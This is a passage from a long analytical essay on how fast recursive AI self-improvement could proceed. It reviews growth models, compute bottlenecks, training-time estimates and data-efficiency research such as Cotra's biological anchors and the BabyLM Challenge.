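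2. Together they improve it about as fast as Moore's Law improves computer hardware. Hall's figures imply a continuous growth rate of 0.6 a year, which multiplies ability by about 1.8 annually.
3. Dividing 0.6 by 30,000 gives each researcher's contribution, 0.00002 a year.
4. A single human-level AI that works on itself contributes the same amount. At that rate, it would take about 35,000 years to double its ability.

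Hall called this rate "essentially flat". The rate also assumes that the AI works on itself full time, whereas he expected it to earn its living and have perhaps 10 per cent of its resources left for research. Such an AI would do better to work as an accountant and spend its salary on new hardware every year. It could not expect to catch up later, because everyone else's technology would be improving too. He thought this conclusion would hold even if the AI devoted all its resources to improving itself and the field needed only 1 per cent as many researchers, in which case the doubling would still take about 350 years.

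*Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* states the condition on which the trade argument rests, that self-improvement gives an AI a compounding lead only if it is the fastest way to improve. If trading with everyone else is faster, the AI advances along with the wider economy. In *How Quickly Will Machine Intelligence Take Off?*, the writer Tim Tyler replies that a small share of a very large income would still pay for an enormous research budget. That is true of an AI that is already rich, but Hall was asking how it would become rich.

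Tyler's better reply is that an AI researcher, unlike a human one, can be copied once it has matured. Richard Loosemore and Ben Goertzel make the same point in *Why an Intelligence Explosion is Probable* (2011). They argue that human experts must start from scratch in every generation, while copies of one trained AI would make "an instant community of collaborating experts". Anna Salamon (2011), of the Singularity Institute, expected such a population to grow until one more AI would earn less than its computing cost. On this view, the available hardware limits the number of researchers.

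That limit could be severe at first. In 2007, Hall estimated that one human-level AI would need a machine as powerful as the world's ten or so largest supercomputers. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that such a requirement would slow the early stages, because a massive effort might produce hundreds of these machines but probably not a million within a couple of years.

Thirty thousand copies also may not be a community in Hall's sense. He valued the scientific community because its members make different mistakes, while identical copies would start with the same blind spots. Salamon remarks that developers could edit and test variants of an AI as quickly as other software. That might solve the problem, but only if they could produce useful variety on purpose.

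Hall himself considered mass copying. He imagined that the 30,000 researchers build an AI able to do their work, start 30,000 copies of it and resign, leaving their salaries to pay for its computers. The salaries buy more computing over time because of Moore's Law, and the copies also improve their own programs, which Hall assumed would happen at about the same rate. The combined growth rate is 1.2 a year, which multiplies the effective workforce by 3.3 annually. After ten years the workforce is equivalent to about five billion people, which Hall regarded as an upper bound.

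He meant the calculation as an answer to people who expected a superhuman machine to appear overnight. The growth it describes is far slower than that, but still very fast compared with a child's development. A baby born on the day the researchers resigned would be ten years old when the machine workforce, doubling about every seven months, reached five billion.

Hall's upper bound also doesn't follow from his own figures. If each researcher contributes 0.00002 a year, a workforce ten times as large should improve AI ten times as fast, but Hall kept the rate of improvement fixed while the workforce grew. If the rate rises in proportion to the workforce, the total becomes infinite after about twenty months, even without better hardware. That isn't a realistic forecast, because extra researchers usually add less than the ones before them. For the same reason, it is wrong to divide progress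 into equal shares, and a lone AI would contribute more than Hall's figure.

The outcome depends on how quickly the value of extra research effort falls. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) compares the recent rate of improvement in AI software with the growth in research effort, measured by the number of human researchers. It concludes that software is probably improving faster than effort is growing, which favours a faster pace than Hall allowed. However, the number of researchers is a rough measure of effort, because they also had more computing power for experiments each year.

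### Thousands of small insights

Robin Hanson reached a similar position from the history of technology. In 2008 he debated the speed of self-improvement with Yudkowsky in online posts, later collected in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that uses its tools to improve one another and keeps the results to itself until it can dominate most industries. He noted that tools often help improve other tools, but that these bursts of improvement usually run out quickly. He counted no more than three in human history that had substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

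Hanson's closest real example of UberTool was the team led by the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to create a rapidly improving set of tools, including tools for making better tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But the team did not become radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it broke up after Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s. Hanson doubted that seeing a modern computer would have helped Engelbart much. He thought effective tools need a few key ideas plus "thousands of small insights" that usually accumulate from a large community of builders and users.

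Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's project lacked "recursivity", meaning how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own work. A better mouse, for example, did not improve the engineers' brains. Hanson did not see why AIs should have a larger cumulative advantage than human teams with good tools. One case cannot settle the matter, and Engelbart's loss of funding might explain much of the failure.

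Hanson mainly asked whether one project could pull far ahead of the rest. He expected information leaks to prevent this, because competitors copy what works, as they did during the spread of farming and industry. His argument doesn't imply slow progress, because if every laboratory quickly copies the leader, the whole field can advance rapidly without anyone gaining much of a lead.

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017) that intelligence depends on surroundings as well as the brain. A child who grows up without language or human company does not become a capable adult, however good their brain is. Most of a modern person's abilities depend on books, tools and institutions that earlier generations built. He concluded that a better artificial brain would achieve little by itself, and that its surroundings would improve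 only at the pace of civilisation. He added that science already improves its own methods, yet its progress looks roughly steady despite enormous growth in the number of scientists.

However, a machine can start inside civilisation. Its developers can give it the same books and software that people use, and its copies can become part of one another's surroundings. Chollet's point about science is harder to answer. Steady progress despite growing effort suggests that each discovery takes more work than the last, which would slow machine researchers too. But human societies add scientists over decades. If the number of machine researchers doubled every few months, progress could speed up for a while even as discoveries became harder.

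### Sandberg's seven bottlenecks

In January 2011 the futurist Anders Sandberg asked an email discussion list what would most limit how fast intelligence could amplify itself. He suggested seven bottlenecks. Loosemore and Goertzel replied that none was likely to prevent a rise from human level to between 100 and 1,000 times that level. The table gives their replies and an objection to each.

| Bottleneck | Loosemore and Goertzel's reply | Objection |
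|---|---|---|
| Economic growth | Competition to develop AI would itself drive growth | Power stations and factories still take years to build |
| Investment | Governments and companies would pour money into a working system | Somebody must first fund a system good enough to convince them |
| Gathering information by experiment | More intelligent researchers would find faster experiments | They give no estimate of how much faster |
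| Software complexity | The AI could leave its software alone and move to faster hardware | Somebody has to develop that hardware |
| Hardware demands | Costs would fall, so a shortage would slow only the early stages | The early stages could last for years |
| Bandwidth | Separate AIs could work on separate problems, and a single mind could first use much faster signals than the brain's | Some problems do not divide well |
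| Light-speed delays | Electronic signals could give a 1,000-fold speed-up over the brain before distance mattered | This may not apply to a mind spread across a large data centre |

Slow experiments matter to both arguments because children and scientists both have to wait for results. Loosemore and Goertzel accept that more intelligence may not speed up some physical processes, just as nine women cannot produce a baby in one month. But they suggest that a cleverer experimenter could sometimes avoid the wait. For example, an AI might find a tiny experiment that yields the same information sooner than watching a silicon crystal grow.

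Loosemore and Goertzel also argue that today's laboratories are short of good scientists, and that it would be a strange coincidence if they had reached the physical limit on the speed of experiments at the same time. This is a fair reason to expect some improvement, but not a 1,000-fold one, because laboratories might be only a few times slower than the limit allows. They add that companies complain about the cost of researchers, not about how long physical processes take. Drug companies are an obvious exception, since their trials may have to follow patients for years.

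Loosemore and Goertzel's reply doesn't address most of the argument from experience, because they date the explosion from the moment a well-qualified AI "turns up for work at an AGI research laboratory", after it has been built and trained. They also say that even a century-long climb to 1,000 times human level would count as an explosion of sorts. In a commentary on their chapter as published in 2012, the futurist Peter Bishop complained that they never define an explosive rate. A reader could accept their conclusion and still expect an AI to take longer to improve itself than a child takes to grow up.

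If the argument from society is right, an AI working alone should gain little from extra time to think, and a crowd of identical copies should run out of ideas sooner than an equally large group of varied researchers. Progress should follow the total effort of people and machines, and speed up substantially only when machines do much of the field's research. Leading laboratories should also find it hard to stay far ahead. A small, isolated project that pulled years ahead of everyone would be strong evidence against Hanson's view. Hall's upper bound is easier to test because it implies that the effective research workforce will double no faster than about every seven months. Faster doubling for several years would show that his bound was too low, though a large community might still be doing the work.

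## The view that the slowest step sets the pace

Hall's bound, one doubling of the research workforce every seven months, treats self-improvement as a single process. The philosopher Toby Ord instead describes many loops of very different lengths in Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). He notes that an AI system can redesign its own scaffold in seconds. Designing a better way to pretrain a model, the long first stage in which it learns from human-made data, takes months. Developing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest features on today's chips, takes decades. The longest loop takes roughly a hundred million times as long as the shortest.

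The shortest loops set the pace only briefly. Ord expects that a fixed model redesigning its own scaffold would find some improvements and then run out, because the model stays the same. Yampolskiy's optimising program also soon stops gaining from work on its own code. To keep improving, the system eventually needs a new training method, a new model or a new chip, and has to wait for the slower loop that produces it. On this view, the timescale depends on which slow steps the next improvement needs and how far anyone can shorten them.

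### The growth equation

Most mathematical models of self-improvement start from one equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A is a measure of the AI's ability, and dA/dt is the rate at which A grows. The constant k sets the overall speed, and r describes how strongly present ability affects further growth. When A doubles, its growth rate rises by a factor of 2^r. But the next doubling requires twice as large an increase in A, so it takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the one before.

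The table shows what this means for a system that starts at A = 1, with k set at 1 and time in years.

| Value of r | Years taken by the first three doublings | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 2, 4 | A straight line |
| 1/2 | 0.83, 1.17, 1.66 | Faster than a straight line, slower than exponential |
| 1 | 0.69, 0.69, 0.69 | Exponential |
| 2 | 0.50, 0.25, 0.125 | Infinite after one year |

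Below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last. At 1, the doubling time stays constant. Above 1, the doublings speed up so much that the equation gives infinite ability at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real system to reach infinite ability. The equation could still describe much of the growth before some limit slows it.

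Growth economists explain r through three effects. Researchers working at the same time duplicate some of one another's work, and ideas become harder to find as people use up the easy ones. The third effect works in the other direction, because more efficient AI lets the same computers run more AI researchers. If A measures efficiency, r is above 1 when the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of the work slows it.

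### Why the length of a cycle matters

In the growth equation, every improvement instantly speeds up the search for the next, but real feedback takes time. When a microphone picks up its own loudspeaker from 30 metres away, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to arrive, so the howl builds in steps. That delay is usually too short to matter, but an AI company may need months to turn a research result into a better model.

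The delay can prevent ability from ever becoming infinite. If the system in the last row of the table can use its gains only at the end of each year, its ability goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. Under the original equation, ability becomes infinite after one year, when the delayed system has only doubled. The delayed system's later growth is faster than any exponential, but its ability is still finite after any number of years because each year adds a finite amount.

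Ord then lets the cycles vary in length. He proves that ability grows without limit by a finite date if, and only if, two things are true:

1. The lengths of all the cycles add up to a finite time.
2. The gains from all the cycles add up to an infinite amount.

A finite number of finite gains can't add up to infinity, so an endless series of cycles has to fit in before the date. That is possible only if the cycles shrink towards zero quickly enough. If the first cycle takes a year and each one after it takes half as long as the last, they all fit into two years. But if the cycles take one year, half a year, a third of a year and so on, their total length eventually passes any limit. The gains also can't shrink too fast, or their total will stay below some ceiling however many cycles there are.

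Meeting one condition doesn't make up for failing the other, which leads to some odd results. Ord compares two loops, which I have expressed in years by setting the first cycle of each to one year.

In the first loop, the cycles last 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/4 of a year, and each one multiplies A by 2^A. In the second, the cycles shrink slightly faster, in proportion to 1/n^1.01, and the nth cycle adds 1/n to A. Only the second loop has a singularity, with A reaching infinity after about a century. But if both loops start at A = 1, then after four cycles, which take a little over two years, A has 620 digits in the first loop and is about 3 in the second. The theorem therefore identifies the shape of the growth, but a process without a singularity can still grow far faster than one with a singularity over any period that people care about.

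Because the length of a cycle matters, Ord suggests that it may be good policy to require leading AI companies to report their generation times. A falling doubling time shows that growth is accelerating, but only a falling generation time could produce a singularity. In the yearly example above, ability doubles about eleven times during the fifth year, a doubling time of 34 days, although each cycle still takes a full year. Similarly, monthly growth that rose from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent would not be enough to show that a singularity was coming.

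Some measures of an AI's performance could reach infinity without its abilities becoming unlimited. If an AI stopped making mistakes on a set of routine tasks, its average time between failures would be infinite, but its accuracy would be 100 per cent. It might still learn slowly or lack originality.

Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone can shorten the cycles towards zero. He considers it plausible that AI would first improve at the pace of human research, then accelerate as machines took over the work, and then settle into faster exponential growth once the cycles could shrink no further. Eventually it would level off near some limit on ability. Even a constant tenfold speed-up in the middle stages would fit a decade of progress into a year.

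### Solomonoff's doublings with a floor

In Ray Solomonoff's 1985 model, the source of the argument Yudkowsky made at seventeen, the first doubling of computing speed takes two years and each later one takes half as long as the one before, so an endless series of doublings fits into four years. The model meets both of Ord's conditions, since the cycle times have a finite sum and every cycle doubles the speed. If there were a minimum cycle time, the sum would no longer be finite.

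The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that the cycles can fit into a finite period even if speed doesn't double each time. They fit if the nth generation of machines is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose that designing, making and installing a faster chip always takes at least three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, as before. The fifth also takes three months, instead of about six weeks as in Solomonoff's model. After four years, computers are 32 times as fast as at the start, and from then on their speed rises 16-fold a year instead of reaching a singularity.

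A longer floor makes a much larger difference. If each cycle takes at least a year, computers are eight times as fast after four years and then double in speed every year. After six years they are 32 times as fast, compared with about 8,000 times with the three-month floor. The two versions are identical for the first three years, so no one could tell from early progress which floor applied.

Three months is a generous assumption for chips. Ord notes that sustaining Moore's Law has taken more and more labour and money, and that there is a limit to how quickly manufacturers can produce a new generation, especially when it requires a new method. The model is more useful as a demonstration than as a hardware forecast.

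### When one stage gets faster

A single stage can set a minimum length for the whole cycle. A company might take six months to produce each new model, with two months of research, three of training and one of testing. If AI made the research ten times faster and left the other stages unchanged, research would take 0.2 months and the whole cycle would take 4.2 months, which is only 1.4 times faster. Even instant research would leave a four-month cycle, 1.5 times faster than the original. Companies' reports that AI speeds up their researchers therefore don't measure how much faster the whole cycle runs.

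Releasing models more often doesn't necessarily shorten the loop either. The company could train one model while testing another, and release a new one every three months. But it would still take 4.2 months of research, training and testing to turn an idea into a better AI researcher.

The company could instead keep the two months of research and fit twenty months' worth of work into them. The cycle would still take six months, but each new model might be a much larger improvement on the last. How much larger depends on whether the extra research yields useful ideas or soon has to wait for experiments. The slowest stage therefore limits how often the system can improve much more than it limits the size of each improvement.

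### How delay limits amplification

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, separates the question of whether feedback builds up from the question of how fast it does so. His model uses a reproduction number, R, which has the same threshold of 1 as k in Yudkowsky's reactor comparison:

R = χa/σ

The letter a is how much a gain in AI ability could raise the productivity of later research. The fraction χ is the part of that boost that survives testing, integration and deployment, and σ is the rate at which further progress gets harder. Suppose a small gain could raise later productivity by 3 per cent, half of that survives, and the next gain becomes 1 per cent harder to find. R is then 3 × 0.5 / 1 = 1.5, so the effects of small improvements grow from cycle to cycle.

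The formula includes neither the delay nor the overall pace of research. A slow loop can therefore still be self-amplifying, and a loop with R above 1 may at first look like ordinary progress. A company that spends heavily can also make rapid progress while R is below 1.

Once research becomes very fast, the time an improvement takes to return as greater research productivity, τ, limits how quickly its effect can grow. Each trip round this loop can multiply the effect by at most R, so the growth rate can't exceed ln(R)/τ, however quickly the researchers work. If R is 2 and τ is half a year, the limit is 1.39 a year, or one doubling every six months. A shorter delay would raise the limit.

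Burtsev also simulated the passage from AGI to ASI, with a delay of half a year. The passage took 72 years without feedback and 0.45 years with the strongest feedback he tried. He presents these figures as illustrations, because nobody has measured the strength of the feedback and he chose where to place both thresholds. The 0.45-year passage is shorter than the delay, so all the help that AI gave to research during it came from systems that predated AGI. A large change can therefore take less time than the minimum cycle if earlier cycles have already made progress fast enough.

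His model can also represent several organisations that learn from one another. Their combined R can be above 1 even when each organisation's own R is below 1. This gives some mathematical support to Hall's view that a community could sustain improvement even if a single mind could not. For a group, the delay also includes the time organisations take to copy or adapt one another's advances.

### How quick a software-only explosion might be

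Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden tried to quantify the fastest plausible case in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). They held the amount of computing power fixed, so that progress didn't depend on making more chips, and considered only improvements in software, including algorithms and training data. Their model starts when an AI company can replace each of its researchers with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person.

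That is 900 times as much research labour, but they expected software to improve only about eight times as fast at first, with a range from 2 to 32. Extra researchers duplicate one another's work, and all of them need computing power for experiments. In one of their calculations, 30 times as many researchers speed up progress 2.8 times, and researchers who think 30 times as fast speed it up 5.5 times, which gives a combined factor of 15. They chose a lower central estimate partly because earlier AI systems would already have made some of the easy improvements.

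Progress then accelerates if software doubles more than once each time the total research effort so far doubles, and slows if it doubles less than once. Davidson and Houlden used a range of 0.4 to 3.6 software doublings, with a median of 1.2. The number of doublings is different from the r in the growth equation, though both have the same threshold.

They then ran the model many times with values drawn from their ranges, and reported these chances:

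| Progress at recent rates | Within one year | Within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least three years' worth | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least ten years' worth | About 20% | About 10% |

"Progress" here includes the contribution of extra computing power in recent years. They assumed this was half the total, so software alone has to make six years' worth of advances to deliver three years of overall progress.

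Most of the speed comes from the initial jump. With the median values, software's doubling time falls immediately from three months to about 11 days, but the next doubling is only about 3 per cent quicker. Even if the pace then stayed constant, a year would bring eight years of software progress, or four years of progress overall. Sustained acceleration matters mainly for the ten-year result, which also requires software to start far from its limits.

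Several of the adjustments behind the median of 1.2 are judgements, and slightly different ones would put it below 1. Davidson and Houlden began with 1.4, an estimate from research on image recognition, and raised it to about 4 to allow for greater capability and improvements made after the main training run. They lowered it to 1.2 because computing power would no longer grow and ideas would become harder to find. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in its exact numbers.

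Their result supports an intermediate timescale. Three years of progress in one year would be very fast for a research field, but much slower than the days or weeks in some predictions. The result also excludes the time needed to train the AI, because the model starts with AI that can already do a trained researcher's job.

### Training each new model from scratch

Training runs seem likely to set a minimum time for each round of self-improvement, since a better algorithm often helps only after developers have used it to train a new model. Davidson examined this constraint in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He estimated that a leading model's training run takes about three months and that the gap between leading models is one to two years.

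He first estimated that software would have to double about five times before the pace of improvement doubled. To double the speed of the whole cycle, developers must also halve the training time. They can use one more doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model with half the computation, instead of training a better one. This raises the number of doublings from five to six, so acceleration takes about 20 per cent longer. In a very explosive case, where one doubling would have been enough, retraining raises the number to two and has a much larger effect.

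Davidson also built simple spreadsheet models in which AI takes over research suddenly, before anyone has shortened the training runs. The table shows how many months the models take to reach infinite ability, an endpoint he used for convenience.

| Software doublings needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run of 100 days | First training run of 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
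| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining makes the process take about three times as long with a 100-day training run and about twice as long with a 30-day run. Davidson concluded that an explosion lasting less than ten months was unlikely if training still took three months when AI took over the research. He thought such a fast explosion was much more plausible if developers had already cut training to a month or less.

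Both calculations assume that training can keep getting shorter. Five halvings would cut a 100-day run to about three days, but some parts of training may have to happen in sequence however many chips a company uses. Davidson acknowledges that retraining would slow progress much more if developers could not divide the work among enough chips. His analysis is good evidence that retraining need not prevent acceleration at the start, but it doesn't rule out the kind of floor Ord expects later.

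Some improvements, such as better prompts, better tools and cheaper ways to run an existing model, can take effect without a new training run. They could produce rapid progress for a while, though Ord's point about scaffolds suggests that such gains would run out if the model never changed.

### Whether experiments would run short of computing power

AI researchers would also need computing power for their experiments. Sceptics argue that machine learning researchers have to run experiments to find out what works. If the supply of computing power is fixed, a million extra researchers might spend most of their time waiting for it.

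Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Above 1, researchers can make up for scarce computing power, for example by choosing experiments more carefully. Below 1, each input limits the usefulness of the other. If labour and computing power start with equal weight in the standard formula, even unlimited labour could only double effective research effort at an elasticity of 0.5, but could raise it 16-fold at 0.8.

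Davidson's Forethought essay *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument from the research institute Epoch AI that inputs often limit each other in this way elsewhere in the economy. Davidson replies that labour can probably replace computing power more easily in AI research than inputs can replace each other in other industries. He sees a good chance that computing power would not slow an intelligence explosion until its late stages. Even a firm limit on the speed of research might be high, and research 16 times as fast would be a huge change.

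Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure the elasticity. They collected 27 company-years of data, from between 2014 and 2024, on staff numbers, pay, computing prices and computing use at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. If the two inputs can replace each other easily, companies should buy much more computing power per employee as computing becomes cheaper relative to pay.

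They did, and the first model gave an elasticity of 2.58. Whitfill and Wu's second model counts how many experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest AI models. The price of computing fell, but the AI models grew so much that the cost of one such experiment rose faster than pay. The second model gave an elasticity of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative value, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

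The data can't show which model is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. In the second model, this assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant. They warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result.

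The two models lead to opposite conclusions. If the elasticity is above 1, an explosion is possible as long as ideas do not become harder to find too quickly. If it is below 1, an explosion requires improvements to become easier to find as algorithms get better. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because human researchers could then produce an explosion without AI. In a later online exchange, Whitfill accepted that the elasticity might also change over time, with progress accelerating for a while and then fizzling out.

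The strength of this view depends largely on whether small experiments can replace large ones. As Forethought has argued, better algorithms reduce the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed set of computers could run more experiments every year. But Josephson reports in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most tend to take the most computing power to find and test. If that pattern continues, small experiments would mainly find the less important improvements.

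Ho and Whitfill make a more pessimistic calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They attribute about two-thirds of research output to computing power and one-third to labour, whereas Davidson and Houlden gave the two equal weight. With Ho and Whitfill's weights, if only labour can grow, the returns to research fall to about a third of their previous value, which puts them below 1. Ho and Whitfill propose giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their progress, which would be much better evidence than company spending records.

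Some bottlenecks would remain even with more computing power for experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models two kinds of progress: the share of research tasks that AI can do, and the amount of work it can do with a given amount of computing power. In his model, the slower kind eventually sets the pace. If AI could do only half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour would raise research output only about sixfold under his central assumptions, because people would still have to do the rest. If AI learned to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, its fixed computing power would be spread more thinly among them.

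Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and an explosion requires both to exceed 1. When simulations allow for the uncertainty in these estimates, an explosion occurs in 49 per cent of them. It never occurs in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but occurs in 85 per cent of the fifth with the fastest. The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments, and including it would probably lower the 49 per cent figure.

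## Whether more computing shortens the learning

AI companies need computing power to train each new model as well as to run experiments. If adding processors always made learning proportionally faster, twenty years of human learning might fit into days or hours. The actual time depends on how much computation the learning takes and how much of that computation a machine can do at once.

### Twenty years in arithmetic operations

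Computer scientists measure the work of training in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic operations, and a machine's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, estimated how many FLOP/s a computer would need to do everything a brain can do. He consulted more than 30 experts and gave most weight to estimates of what it would take to imitate the brain's own mechanisms. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* gives the simplest version of this kind of estimate. The brain has about 10^15 synapses, the connections between neurons. Each passes on a signal about once a second, and each signal counts as roughly one operation.

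Carlsmith found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s plausible and thought 10^15 was more likely than not to be enough. He put the chance that a computer would need more than 10^21 FLOP/s at under 10 per cent.

Twenty years is about 630 million seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs about 6 × 10^23 operations in that time. A cluster of 200,000 chips similar to Nvidia's H100, each capable of about 10^15 FLOP/s, performs 8 × 10^19 operations a second if it achieves 40 per cent of that speed in practice.

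| Assumed speed of the brain (FLOP/s) | Operations in twenty years | Time on the cluster |
|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 6 × 10^21 | 80 seconds |
| 10^15 | 6 × 10^23 | 2.2 hours |
| 10^17 | 6 × 10^25 | 9 days |
| 10^21 | 6 × 10^29 | 250 years |

These times assume that a machine learns as much from each operation as a brain does, which Carlsmith does not claim. He estimated the computing power needed to run a system as capable as the brain, given the right software, and warned that the software might be very hard to create. He also pointed out that training a system takes far more computation than running it. One image-recognition network needs about 10^10 operations to classify a picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many.

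The calculation also assumes that the machine can do the work in parallel. At Carlsmith's central estimate, the cluster matches 80,000 brains, but 80,000 learners at human speed would each gain only an afternoon's experience. To give one mind twenty years of experience in that afternoon, the cluster would have to run it 80,000 times as fast as a person, and everything it learned from would have to supply experience at that speed.

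### Cotra's lifetime anchor

In *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Cotra (2020) used almost the same calculation to help predict the arrival of "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution. She assumed that a person takes a billion seconds, or about 32 years, to reach peak productivity, which gives 10^24 operations. She called this the lifetime anchor and gave it only 5 per cent of the weight in her forecast.

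Cotra did not expect 10^24 operations to be enough, so she multiplied the figure by about 1,000, a number she chose "somewhat arbitrarily". One reason was that existing programs needed far more experience than a person gets in a lifetime. Another was that babies may be born with useful expectations about faces, language and the edges of objects, which a machine would have to acquire some other way. She also thought a lifetime of learning was more like making a device than running one. Artificial devices tend to be 10 to 1,000 times worse than their natural counterparts in energy use, but 1,000 to 100,000 times worse in the cost of making them.

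On the 200,000-chip cluster, 10^24 operations take three and a half hours, and 1,000 times as many take 145 days. Cotra then lowered the probability she gave to amounts of computing that companies could already have afforded. According to Epoch AI, her final median for this anchor was about 10^28 operations, which would take the cluster four years. Estimates of a machine's training time range from a few hours to several years, depending mainly on how much less efficiently it learns than a brain.

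The most common criticism of the lifetime anchor is that it leaves out what evolution built into a newborn's brain. Cotra estimated that all animal brains performed 10^41 operations over hundreds of millions of years of evolution, far more than any computer could. However, the human genome holds only about 750 megabytes, so what evolution gives a newborn must fit in much less space than a modern AI model. Researchers might find an equivalent with far less computation than evolution used, but its small size doesn't make it easy to find.

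The AI researcher Steven Byrnes thinks Cotra's factor of 1,000 is much too high. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"*, he supposes that the brain learns by a method quite unlike that of today's neural networks, and that researchers eventually discover it. A machine using that method should need about as much experience as a person. It should also need less computation than a simulated brain, because programmers could write the method directly. For example, one line of code for a sine wave could replace a ring of 30 neurons that keeps a pulse of activity circulating. The reasoning is sound if his suppositions are true, but nobody has yet found such a method.

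Byrnes also considered how long the training would take in calendar time. Training AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the computer game StarCraft, took about 10^23 operations over 14 days. A run ten times as large would take 140 days on the same hardware and could contain thirty years of experience, which is about 80 times human speed. This assumes that the brain's method can be divided among chips as well as AlphaStar's was. He thought it probably could, because the brain does much of its work in parallel and most of its connections are short enough to stay within one chip.

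Better algorithms also reduce the computation that learning requires. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's forecast, identifies underestimating this progress as her largest error. She expected algorithms to become about 1.3 times as efficient each year, but the true figure was about three. At that rate, a training run that takes 145 days this year would take 48 days next year on the same chips. The figure measures only computation, so it doesn't show that models need a third as much experience each year.

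### What recent models have used

Recent models have already used far more computation than the twenty-year figure from the lifetime calculation. OpenAI and xAI have not published totals, but outsiders estimate that it took about 2 × 10^25 operations to train GPT-4, released in 2023, and 5 × 10^26 to train Grok 4, released in 2025. These are about 30 and 800 times the twenty-year figure. GPT-4 had a wider knowledge of facts than any person, but unlike most twenty-year-olds, it could not learn an ordinary job by doing it.

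One lifetime's worth of computation is therefore not enough with companies' current methods. Either those methods learn less from each operation than the brain does, or the brain does more computation than Carlsmith's central estimate. The evidence is still compatible with Cotra's adjusted figures, because Grok 4 used only about half of 10^27 operations.

GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, shows why computation and experience need separate measures. Its training used about 3 × 10^23 operations, half the twenty-year figure. But its training text came to 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), which Cotra estimates would take a person about 100 lifetimes to read. The training therefore used about three trillion operations for each second a person would spend reading the text, some 300 times fewer than the central estimate for a brain in one second.

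Developers can use extra computing power to process more text, or to extract more from each piece of text. Processing more text has produced most of the progress so far. It works only while there is more text to process, and it does little for a machine that has to learn from a few days at a new job.

### Learning from a child's share of words

A child hears or reads fewer than 100 million words by about the age of thirteen. Meta trained its Llama 2 models, released in 2023, on 2 trillion tokens, or about 1.5 trillion words, 15,000 times as many. A person reading 250 words a minute for sixteen hours a day would need 17,000 years to get through that text, whereas Meta trained the models on it in about six months. Computing power has therefore already made learning from text much faster than human reading allows, though the machine needs far more text than a person does.

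Children learn from more than words. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received around 10^14 bytes of data through the eyes, comparable to all the text used to train a large language model. Counting visual data makes children look less efficient, but it can't explain the whole difference between children and models, because children who are blind from birth also learn to speak fluently.

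The BabyLM Challenge, an annual competition, tests how well a language model can learn from roughly as many words as a child does. The main track allows 100 million words, and a smaller one allows 10 million. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026) describes the competition as an effort to help engineers train models with less data and to help scientists understand how children learn grammar.

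*Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) reports that the winning models in the first round, in 2023, beat Llama 2 on the competition's own tests despite training on far less data. In one of these tests, the model has to prefer a grammatical sentence to a nearly identical ungrammatical one, such as "the dogs bark" to "the dogs barks". Wilcox (2025) concluded that models can learn robust rules of language from a human amount of text, though not yet in a way that plausibly resembles human learning. Adult competence also takes much more than grammar, so these results don't show that 100 million words could produce a useful researcher.

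More computing helped even when the number of words was fixed. After the second round, in 2024, the organisers found that a method's average score was strongly related to how much computation it used. Models can go over the same text repeatedly, whereas a child hears most sentences once. The current rules allow ten passes through the text but, according to *Squeezing More from Limited Data with Recursive Transformers* (2026), do not limit the total number of calculations (FLOP).

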